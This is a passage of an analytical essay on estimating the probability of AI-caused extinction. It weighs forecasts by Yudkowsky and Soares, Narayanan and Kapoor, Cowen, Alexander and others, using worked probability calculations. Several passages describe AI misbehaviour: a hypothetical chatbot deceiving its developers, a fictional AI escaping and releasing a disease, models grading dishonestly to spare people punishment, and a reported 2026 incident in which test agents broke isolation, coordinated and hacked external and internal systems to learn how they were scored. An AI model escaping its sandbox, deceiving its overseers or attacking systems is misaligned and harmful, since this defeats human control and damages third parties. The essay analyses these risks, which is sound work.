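| 50% | 77% | 5.1% |

If the fallback is 10%, it contributes over nine tenths of the reassuring total, even though the forecaster is 90% sure that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues consider the fallback the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

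### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues consider a safety report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

More than one in a thousand arguments are probably flawed. "Probing the Improbable" cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

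Safety arguments have contained mistakes even when the risk was the end of the world. The safety argument for an American particle accelerator relied partly on the fact that planets and stars have survived similar collisions in nature. Five years after the machine started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, at less than one in a trillion a year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the probability to fall back on if the argument is wrong is rarely 0% or 100%.

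*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, which are smaller than the chance of copying a number incorrectly.

In physics, correcting for a possible flaw in the argument matters mainly when the estimated probability is tiny. If the chance of a flaw is very small, the correction might change a 10% estimate to 10.001%. Arguments about superintelligence have no tested theory behind them, so the chance of a flaw in them is more like tens of percent, and the correction matters whatever the estimate.

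Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, tells Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he ranks extinction from AI with the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. He gives no figure, but suppose he means one in a million. If he is 95% sure of his reasons and would put the chance at 1% if they were wrong, his overall estimate should be about 500 in a million. He would need to be 99.99% sure of his reasons to bring it down to two in a million. One of them is that science fiction has spread the fear, which helps explain why people have it but is weak evidence that it is false.

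A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two reassuring arguments are independent and each is 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 1%, and the total in the earlier example falls from 1.1% to 0.2%. But if both depend on people noticing a dangerous AI in time, they can fail together, so the second adds little. The same is true of two alarming arguments that both depend on an AI wanting as much power as it can get.

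### Whether surprises would help

The probability to fall back on if the argument is wrong depends on what usually happens when people misunderstand what they are building. Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, contrasts aviation with programming. Flights normally go well, and it often takes several independent failures to cause a crash, such as bad weather, a misheard message and a skipped checklist item. A new program normally fails the first time it runs, and fixing the first bug reveals the second. People who don't fully understand their code therefore have more reason to expect failure than people in aviation, where an unspecified mistake is usually harmless.

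If building a superintelligence is like writing a new program, ignorance is a reason for pessimism. Langosco gives the example of a security engineer who thinks a company's system is almost certainly insecure. The reply "you don't completely understand it, so you might be wrong" shouldn't reassure anyone.

He then sketches how somebody might arrive at 90%, using numbers that are not his own. This person imagines humans going extinct in nearly every future, so the probability inside their model is 99%. The model is surely wrong somewhere, but most technical surprises would make things worse, because safety methods rely on assumptions about what the AI will be like. Some political and scientific surprises would help, such as regulation that gives people ten more years or better ways to see what is happening inside an AI. If these have a 10% chance in total and always prevent the disaster, the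 result is 0.99 × 0.90, or 89%.

One commenter objected that nobody can know failure is the normal outcome without accepting the model that skeptics reject, and Langosco agreed that his post alone shouldn't persuade a skeptic. Another compared the forecast to fear of a bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. People doubt that anyone can make the chemical, or that it would react at all, more than they doubt that the bomb would be hard to defuse. Similarly, a godlike AI may be impossible, or very capable systems may be easy to align, meaning easy to give the goals people intend.

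Whether a forecaster should raise or lower the estimate of danger depends on which belief is mistaken, so saying only "I might be wrong" doesn't settle the direction. If the builders are wrong about how their system will behave, the danger is probably higher than they think, but it is lower than the pessimists think if they are wrong about what anyone can build or how hard it is to align.

Langosco also claims that reaching 90% isn't much harder than reaching 10%, given that the starting probability for a new technology is close to zero. Whether this is true depends on how close to zero it is. Going from 0.1% to 10% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 111, and going from 10% to 90% requires another factor of 81, so the second step is almost as hard as the first. His claim is more plausible for someone who starts at one in a million, because reaching 10% then takes a factor of about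 111,000.

### Ignorance as a reason for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen draws a much calmer conclusion from the same ignorance. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) writes that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era knew what changes they would bring, and that nobody can foresee what AI will bring either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He also distrusts long speculation, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a transformed world would hold together, so people get gloomier the longer they think about it. He concludes that we should "take the plunge".

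In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander uses the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for concluding "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, and that wouldn't be comforting. A clever enough person could list a hundred things the aliens might want to do, such as study us, convert us, buy uranium or colonize Venus, and killing everyone would be only one of them. That doesn't make the risk 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely or equally specific.

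That reply also deals with Cowen's point about scenarios. If we divide the future into 1,000 detailed scenarios with a 0.1% chance each, every one is very unlikely, but if people die out in 300 of them, the chance of extinction is 30%. Forecasters can predict an outcome without knowing the route to it, just as they can predict that the chess engine will win without knowing its moves.

Alexander's summary isn't quite fair to Cowen because it leaves out part of his argument for going ahead. Cowen thinks the long period of safety and slow change that most Americans grew up in is ending anyway, with or without AI. In his view, AI could at least help with other dangers and prolong American leadership, while waiting might mean facing the same problem from Chinese AI. He also supports alignment research and has funded some.

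These are real reasons, but they are forecasts. Cowen expects the good effects of rapid technological change to considerably outweigh the bad. Nobody could know that if the medium-term results of radical technologies were as unpredictable as he says, so he needs a separate argument to get from agnosticism to optimism.

Cowen's historical examples also concern how a technology changes society in the long run, which is a different kind of question. A commenter in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that engineers can predict that a certain nuclear reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society in the long run. Extinction soon after somebody builds a superintelligence would be more like a meltdown than like the Wars of Religion that followed the printing press. However, AI researchers have nothing as good as the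 well-tested physics that reactor engineers use.

### Why not 50%

Alexander's own default is to give a statement 50% if you are totally uncertain about it. His example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". The rule works in that case because both words are meaningless, so there is no more reason to believe the statement than its opposite.

People apply the same rule to extinction. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) reports that Hinton puts the probability at 50% because, he says, "I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number".

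But the answer this gives depends on how someone divides up the outcomes, even when nothing about AI changes. With two outcomes, extinction and survival, each gets 50%. Splitting survival into a world that people still control and one that machines control makes three outcomes, and extinction falls to 33%. Splitting extinction instead, into accidental and deliberate, raises it to 67%.

Defaulting to 50% leads to a contradiction when the same event is given different dates. Someone who knows nothing should give 50% to human extinction by 2050 and, by the same reasoning, 50% to human extinction by 2100. Since the second includes the first, that leaves a 0% chance that humans die out between 2050 and 2100.

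Forecasters have some evidence about extinction, including how AI systems behave today, what the companies are trying to build and how people have handled other dangerous technologies. That evidence may be poor, but it means forecasters are not totally ignorant. Alexander himself said 33% when he wrote the post. He insists that anyone who gives a number other than 50% must make a specific case for it, but for extinction, someone who says 50% has to make a case too.

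### Discounts for high estimates and for low ones

*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* gives reasons to trust alarming arguments less than they seem to deserve. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, wrote it in January 2023. At the time, he put the chance of doom at about 10% and thought estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong.

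His main worry is that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case for danger, while no comparable group had spent as long on the case against it. People whose first reaction is that the risk can't be more than one in a million go off to do something else and never work out their reasons. Newcomers with doubts then meet people who have ready answers. The members of his group compare this to Christian apologetics, where believers can rebut every common objection, partly because few atheists make a career of objecting. But one of them adds that defenders of evolution also had ready answers to creationists, and the defenders were right. So the one-sidedness of a debate is a reason not to be swayed by who wins the arguments, but it isn't evidence that the winners are wrong.

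Sempere is also uneasy about social pressure. He notes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more open to unusual beliefs, true or false. He saw some of this at a summer camp where he taught.

His last reason is that the concepts are vague. Many of the early arguments were about an idealized reasoner such as AIXI, and he doesn't know which of them still hold for neural networks. An argument that an unlimited intelligence would be dangerous may be sound and still not apply to the systems of the next twenty years. He compares it with the classic argument for taxing land, that a tax can't distort the supply of something nobody can make more of. That argument looks airtight, but the tax depends on measuring what the land alone is worth, which is difficult.

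Vague concepts weaken low estimates just as much as high ones. "AI is a tool" and "societies adapt" are no more precise than "power-seeking", and people who call AI just another invention are also extending a concept beyond the cases it came from. Social pressure can push estimates either way depending on where a person works. It raises them among people who worry about AI for a living and probably lowers them in a company whose shares depend on AI, or in a university department where talk of extinction sounds foolish. The selection of arguments mainly favored high estimates in 2023, but it favors them less now that people such as Narayanan and Kapoor have spent years developing the other side.

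A forecaster who applies these discounts should therefore trust both kinds of argument less and rely more on the fallback. By the formula, unknown unknowns should move an estimate toward the fallback, which is presumably well below 50% for someone whose overall estimate is 10%. Sempere instead writes that they should move an estimate toward 50%, and more so the higher the estimate is.

His 10% is also less reassuring than it looks, because he gave only a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking systems would be feasible by 2070. If both figures cover the same period and all the risk comes from such systems, they imply a 25% chance of catastrophe given that the systems are feasible, about three times the 7.9% that Carlsmith's original steps imply.

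A reader who cuts someone's 90% to 60% for model error may be repeating a correction that the person already made when they came down from 99%. Sempere has a weak impression that some of the most worried people report the figure from inside their model without adjusting it, while Langosco thinks people who give high estimates generally have adjusted them. Readers have to ask which figure they are getting, but forecasters could make that unnecessary by giving both. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander at least makes his adjustment visible by leaving some probability on dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

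### Expecting to worry more later

A forecaster may also know which way their estimate is likely to move. Carlsmith, who raised his own figure from 5% to above 10%, calls this predictable updating. He thinks that even when people accept the arguments about a subject as distant and strange as AI, their gut feelings often don't respond. Such people can often guess that they will feel much more worried once they see the machines.

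If new evidence is what will worry them, they should be more worried already. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone says 10% today and thinks there is a 40% chance that next year's models will be alarming enough to raise this to 20%. If a quiet year would leave them at 10%, the average is

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%,

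so they should say 14% now. They can keep the 10% only if a quiet year would lower it to 3.3%.

The rule allows a forecaster to expect a small rise most of the time. For example, a forecaster whose estimate is 10% can consistently expect an 80% chance of raising it to 12% if there is a 20% chance of lowering it to 2%. The rule also applies to expected falls, so a forecaster who expects to be less worried after a few more uneventful years should already be less worried.

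It applies only to changes that evidence would justify. A student about to move to the Bay Area may predict that their estimate will double within a year, but if this would happen because all their new friends say so, it's no reason to double it today. The friends may know something, in which case the student should ask them what it is.

### Evidence that comes too late

Irving (2026) argues that it would be a mistake to wait until the evidence is clear, as many people would prefer to do. His essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, appeared in TIME on 3 October. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. He doesn't claim that the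 number is precise. He argues that several of the most basic disputes about AI are still open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. He wants AI development to pause now.

Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, expects the opposite. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate with Shapira, he says that bad things can happen without causing human extinction, and that people will then have the chance to learn from them and stop.

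The risk of waiting depends on which of them is right. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% if nobody intervenes, and let w be the chance that a clear warning comes in time and people act on it. Waiting then leaves a risk of 0.25 × (1 − w). If w is 90%, the risk is 2.5% and waiting may be reasonable, but if w is 20%, the risk is still 20%.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This supports Korman to some extent, because people survived a serious failure and studied it. But in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) thinks the agents went through nearly the same stages as an attempt to take over would, and mainly lacked the ambition to take over. Such a failure is weak evidence that later ones will also be survivable, and a more capable system with a reason to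 hide might give no warning.

Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks we should probably slow down now, until security and governance are good enough for people to slow or stop development later. This would make w larger in the calculation. It's a better answer to Irving's problem than waiting, and it doesn't require anyone to settle the disputes first.

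### When 2% and 50% lead to the same decision

As with the $50 billion safety rule, forecasters who disagree widely can still agree on a measure if their estimates are on the same side of its threshold, the probability above which it is worth its cost:

cost / (share of the risk removed × loss).

The table counts deaths from a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people and deaths from delays in medical advances. The figures for deaths from delays are invented.

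| Measure | Cost in lives | Share of the risk removed | Worth it above | At 2% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 1 million | 10% | 0.125% | Yes | Yes |
| Ten-year delay | 50 million | 10% | 6.25% | No | Yes |
| Ten-year delay that many companies evade | 50 million | 1% | 62.5% | No | No |

The two forecasters would disagree only about the second measure. For the other two, more research on the exact probability would matter only if it moved one of them across the threshold. Counting future generations among the losses would lower all three thresholds.

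The share of the risk that a delay removes may matter more than the probability. Cowen's worry about China implies that a delay could increase the risk. If a one-year delay has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a twentieth, it removes 4% of the risk on average, and the threshold rises only to 0.31%. If the possible increase is 15% instead, the average reduction is zero, and the delay isn't worth it at any probability.

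Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody else can check such figures, since they want governments to justify restrictions to the people affected. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that justification matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than on others. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would mainly burden the people and companies that use such models. Cowen similarly argues in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) that worriers are too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk.

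The threshold partly answers them. Citizens can support the one-year delay without accepting anyone's 50%, as long as they agree that the risk is above about one in 800. But they would also have to accept that a delay removes a tenth of the risk, which is as much of a guess as the probability. The objection still applies fully to the ten-year delay.

The demand for justification also applies to the people who build the machine. Ord and colleagues made this demand of the physicists who wanted to switch on the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had given a good reason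 to put it that low.

A similar standard for superintelligence would be very hard to meet. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes work by economists who calculate that, if people are as averse to risk as research suggests, the acceptable chance of extinction from advanced AI is below one in 100,000. If the chance of extinction is 10% when a company's safety argument is flawed, the company could meet that limit only if the chance of a flaw were below one in 10,000, which is far lower than the rate of flaws in biomedical papers.

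Some people object that this kind of reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do that, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out. People have, however, described several plausible ways a superintelligence could cause a disaster.

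## Test two confident forecasts: near-certain extinction and ordinary technology

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it.

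We can compare the two forecasts fairly by asking four questions about each. What exactly do the forecasters claim, and on what condition? Which premise does their confidence depend on? What evidence bears on that premise? What would count against the forecast?

### What "everyone dies" claims

The book's title is a conditional forecast. According to a *Book Review* on LessWrong, the condition is that somebody builds a superintelligence in circumstances anything like today's, using anything close to current techniques. *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if that happens. A century without superintelligence therefore wouldn't refute the forecast, nor would a safe superintelligence built after a breakthrough in controlling AI.

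Yudkowsky and Soares avoid giving a probability of extinction. In his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guesses that theirs would be 95% to 99%, while his own is below 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect partial measures to fail, so they want a treaty that stops AI progress worldwide, probably for decades.

They defend their confidence by separating hard calls, such as dates and the exact course of events, from the final outcome, which they consider an easy call. Similarly, nobody can say which plank of a neglected wooden bridge will break first, or in which year, but it's easy to predict that the bridge will eventually fall. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, in which Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defends the book, quotes them as saying it "seems like a hard call" whether one AI will dominate or many will coexist, though they think people die either way.

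An easy call of this kind is only safe if the hard calls make little difference to it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that progress will be slow enough for governments to react. If the risk of extinction is 60% in that case and 99% otherwise, the total is

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.87.

To keep the total at 95%, the risk would have to be at least 86% even when progress is slow. So the authors can be unsure how fast progress will be, but they can't accept that slow progress would lower the risk much.

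Harms reproduces a summary of the book by the forecaster Peter Wildeford. The argument comes down to four steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they can't choose what a system will want.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain power and remove threats, and people are both a threat and a competitor for resources.
3. A superintelligence would win the resulting conflict.
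4. The first failure would be fatal, so nobody could learn from it and try again.

If extinction requires all four steps, each needs a probability of almost 99%, given the ones before it, for extinction to be 95% likely. Instrumental convergence supports the claim about power, but how strongly depends on the goal. The critics focus on the AI's goals and on whether people get only one attempt.

### Goals that training does not fix

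The book's main metaphor for training is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it did this by giving them separate drives, such as hunger, lust and a desire for status. In the modern world, people with these drives often do things that don't pass on their genes, such as using contraception, joining monasteries or devoting their lives to quantum gravity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to work the same way, so that a system learns drives that produced good results in training and then pursues them in situations where the results are terrible.

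Their example is Mink, an imaginary chatbot that a company trains to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat all day. With a small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and has no use for people. With a larger one, it prefers strings of nonsense that trigger its sense of a good conversation more strongly than any conversation does. The example is meant to show that even somebody who expected Mink's goals to go wrong would probably guess the wrong goal. Until it became powerful, Mink would also tell the company that it wanted to have good chats with people, because the company wanted to hear that.

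The philosopher William MacAskill objects that AI developers, unlike evolution, can try to produce systems that will pursue the intended target in unfamiliar environments. They can place a system in strange situations during training and correct what it does there. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms agrees that the analogy with evolution has limited value, but replies that in practice developers will do the equivalent of what evolution did. He says pessimists like him and optimists like MacAskill differ partly in how incompetent they expect people to be.

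If careful developers could give an AI the right goals and careless ones couldn't, "training does not fix goals" becomes mainly a forecast about how companies and governments will behave. The record of companies under commercial pressure gives Harms some support, but few forecasters would be 99% sure how every important company will behave ten years from now.

The book argues that AI will have alien goals because people grow it instead of crafting it. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to craft AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change radically as it rapidly improved itself. She adds that growing AI might make it less alien, since developers train it on human writing. Her example is Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, which raged jealously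 at a journalist whose marriage it had failed to break up. Jealousy is a very human motive. Newer training methods have also made such outbursts extremely rare.

Two different arguments can have the same true conclusion, so Yudkowsky's consistency doesn't show that he is wrong. But if he stayed equally certain of the conclusion when the technology changed completely, his certainty can't come from the facts about current training.

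Another critic has partly changed his mind. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, mainly argued that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. When he republished the review, he added that a recent report from Anthropic suggests AIs may be starting to want things. Anthropic had models grade transcripts, and they gave a positive grade about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would.

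The experiment is good evidence that current models act on preferences nobody asked them to apply, since an honest grader would give the same grade in both cases. It is poor evidence that the preferences are alien, because sparing someone from punishment is a motive most people share. It supports the claim that developers don't fully control models' preferences, but not the claim that those preferences are incompatible with human survival.

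### One attempt or many

The middle of the book tells a story about Sable, an AI that becomes much more capable when a company runs it on all its chips for 16 hours. Sable escapes, gathers money and followers, and secretly causes a cancer epidemic. To find cures, people keep giving it more computing power until it no longer needs them.

Alexander dislikes the story because it adds the assumption that using more chips produces a sudden gain. He expects many competing AIs to improve over years, but under this assumption a single AI becomes dangerous at one moment. Harms answers that the story deliberately uses an AI that can't improve itself much, to show that catastrophe doesn't require an intelligence explosion. He is right that it doesn't require one, but the story still depends on the sudden gain.

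The weakness of the Sable story doesn't refute the prediction that a superintelligence would win, because the story describes only one route among many. But the authors then need some other reason to believe the prediction. It is untested, and the chess games with missing pieces don't settle it, because nobody knows how large a handicap an AI would face in a real conflict.

The authors explain why people would get only one attempt by distinguishing the time before an AI can kill everyone from the time after. Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes them describing the gap between the two as the "most central difficulty" in aligning a superintelligence. Engineers have to do the work while the system is too weak to resist them, but their success only matters once it could resist and a mistake would be fatal.

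Collier thinks this argument requires AI to jump quickly from below human level to far above it, and that the book barely defends this assumption. If progress is continuous, she argues, people get more than one attempt, because they can learn from each system before building the next. Yudkowsky has said that his argument doesn't depend on a jump. Harms adds that continuous progress can still be fast, since *AI 2027* gets to an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends.

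Harms compares the situation to an asteroid on course for the Earth. Lessons from earlier space missions would help people deflect it, but they would get only one attempt. Similarly, he says, work on today's AI is useful but insufficient. A weaker AI that tries to take over and fails would teach people something, but it wouldn't give them experience with an AI that can succeed.

Both sides can be right about this, because the number of attempts matters less than how well the lessons carry over. Let s be the chance that developers learn to control AIs too weak to take over, and c the chance that their methods still work on the first AI that can. The chance that this AI stays under control is s × c. Gradual progress raises s by giving developers more practice. If s is 95% and c is 50%, the chance of keeping control is about 48%. But if c is 5%, the chance of losing control is at least 95%,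 even if developers can control every weaker AI.

Harms gives a good reason why c might be low. A weak AI has little to gain from scheming, so the first AI that could take over might be the first to scheme seriously. But he also says it is hard to tell whether the first dangerous AI will be very similar to current models, and c depends heavily on that similarity. He is right that this uncertainty should worry people, but it doesn't justify 95% confidence that the lessons will fail.

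MacAskill makes much the same point in the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI responds to his review. He asks how anyone can be so confident that everything people do now will be insufficient, including work done with human-level AI and in any extra time they gain. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1% to 40%, with his own figure toward the low end, and wants people to try every technical and political measure that might help.

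One reader asked why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. That is a good reply to someone who says the risk is negligible, which MacAskill doesn't. Bensinger argued that the plan of racing ahead depends on several doubtful assumptions, and that it's hard to be more than 90% sure that all of them hold. MacAskill answered that the book argues that ruin is nearly certain, not that it has a 10% chance. Even a 10% chance would justify costly precautions, as the earlier thresholds showed, so someone can support much of what the authors want without sharing their near-certainty.

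### What would count against near-certain extinction

No event can refute the forecast before somebody builds a superintelligence, and if the forecast is right, nobody will be left to score it. The best available substitute for a direct test is evidence about c. Near-certainty would become hard to defend if safety methods developed on one generation of AI kept working on much more capable ones without new repairs, even when a system had a lot to gain by misbehaving. If each generation needed new repairs, the case for near-certainty would get stronger.

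It is less clear whether they would change their minds. Collier says their thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence", because they cite facts about current AI that support it and turn to pure theory when the facts don't. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that MIRI announced a strategy of "death with dignity" in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, because humanity wasn't going to solve alignment. ChatGPT came out eight months later. A forecaster who was almost certain then and is almost certain now should be able to name some finding since 2022 that lowered the estimate, even if others raised it again.

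Share prices can't settle which forecast is right. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that investors pushed Anthropic's shares 17% above their offer price when trading began on 19 November. The rise shows that they expect profits if the world survives, but someone who expects extinction has no financial reason to sell, because the money would be worthless too.

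### What "normal technology" claims

Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat AI. They use "normal" to mean that AI will remain a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important.

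"AI as Normal Technology" is less confident than its reputation suggests. It presents gradual change as the median outcome, says this isn't certain and gives no probabilities. A median leaves about half the probability on faster change. The paper expects AI to become far more advanced than it is today and doesn't claim that progress will stop there, but it treats what would come next as unknown. It compares this with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for factories but couldn't have predicted computers.

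The two forecasts are therefore not strict opposites, because one is about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence and the other is mostly about the world before anybody does. Someone could think a superintelligence has only a 10% chance of being built by 2050, agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that it would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and expect AI to be a normal technology in the most likely case. That person would put the overall risk of extinction at 9.5%.

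The conflict is sharper over policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. When they republished *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that focusing AI safety on extinction and superintelligence works against a broader conception of safety. A forecast of the median outcome can't establish either claim, though both may be true. To weigh a drastic measure, a government also needs to know how likely the abnormal outcomes are and how much the measure would help if they occurred.

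### How slowly people adopt AI

The confident forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" depends most on the delay between a new ability and its effects. The paper distinguishes inventing an AI method, turning it into products, individual decisions to use those products, and diffusion, the spread of use through society. Each has its own pace, so invention can be very fast while change is slow.

They support this with about 50 examples of machine learning used to predict what individual people will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor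 had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem.

For AI use in general, they cite an August 2024 study, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each assisted hour about 25% more productive.

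According to figures Todd collected, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Tasks and hours are different measures, so use could have grown 1.6-fold or elevenfold in 16 months. If AI still adds 25% wherever people use it, using it for 5.7% of work brings a total gain of about 1.4%. That fits the finding that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP.

The next few years should be more informative. If the share doubles every year from 5.7%, it will reach about 23% by the end of 2027 and 46% by the end of 2028, which is too fast to fit "decades". If it doubles every five years, which does fit, it will be only about 7.5% at the end of 2027 and won't reach 46% until the end of 2040.

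ChatGPT's rapid early growth may not show that AI spreads unusually fast, though people often cite it as proof. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that ChatGPT may have been a well-marketed release of a technology long in development. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is stronger evidence because people are paying for the product, but at July's yearly rate of $100 billion, it is still only about 0.1% of the world economy.

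The slow-diffusion argument is weakest for AI research, the case that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares. AI companies don't need a hospital or a regulator to approve the tools they use for their own research, and AI already writes most of Anthropic's approved code. An intelligence explosion would require fast adoption at only a handful of companies, whose staff build the tools.

This appears to be affecting the pace of invention. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building AI. His company benefits if people believe this, but METR, which doesn't sell AI models, has also found that the pace at Anthropic has almost doubled.

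Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, but a doubled pace of progress would be much slower than that. MacAskill's forecast lies between the two. He expects three to five years of progress in a single year once AI does all AI research, which would already be hard to call normal. He gives a much larger explosion a probability of 10% to 20%.

### Control without out-thinking the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control a system without being smarter than it. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading may have been partly responsible. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These work even if nobody can predict what a trading program will do next. Narayanan and Kapoor envision a future in which more and more jobs consist of controlling AI in ways like this.

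The July 2026 incident tested this idea on the most capable systems then available, with mixed results. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but they coordinated in ways it hadn't anticipated. They hacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

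The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that OpenAI didn't notice anything until Hugging Face told it. A circuit breaker is useless if nobody detects the problem that should trigger it. Slow diffusion didn't protect Hugging Face either, because it was attacked even though it hadn't decided to use these agents.

On the other hand, people stopped the attack, investigated it and published what they found. OpenAI later announced that it wouldn't release its latest model because of safety concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a process like the one that made aviation safe, with many rounds of accidents, investigations and corrections.

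But more use requires more reliable controls. Suppose a company runs 10,000 long agent tasks a week and its controls fail in one of every 100,000, or about five times a year. If it runs ten times as many tasks with the same controls, they will fail about once a week. A normal industry can tolerate this as long as each failure is survivable, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one day a failure won't be. July's attack is evidence about controls on current agents, but nobody has tested controls on a superintelligence.

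The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, which fits the extinction forecast's claim that training doesn't reliably produce the behavior developers intend. But learning how a test is scored is a much more limited aim than taking over the world.

People who see AI as a normal technology can still support regulating it. The Irish Times notes that governments regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power because these industries can do enormous damage. It argues that a takeover of large parts of the internet would be reason enough to act, even without any fear of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulation wherever new uses of AI have serious consequences.

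### Doubts about superintelligence as a concept

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The psychologist Steven Pinker, like Kevin Kelly, objects that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that his argument needs no concept of intelligence beyond the ordinary one, by which GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and some later system to be more intelligent than people.

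This is enough to show that the comparison makes sense, but not how soon AI will pass people or how uneven its abilities will be when it does. Doubts about the concept of "superintelligence" also can't support a confident forecast that nobody will build one by 2040, because if the word were meaningless, that forecast would be too.

### What would count against normal technology

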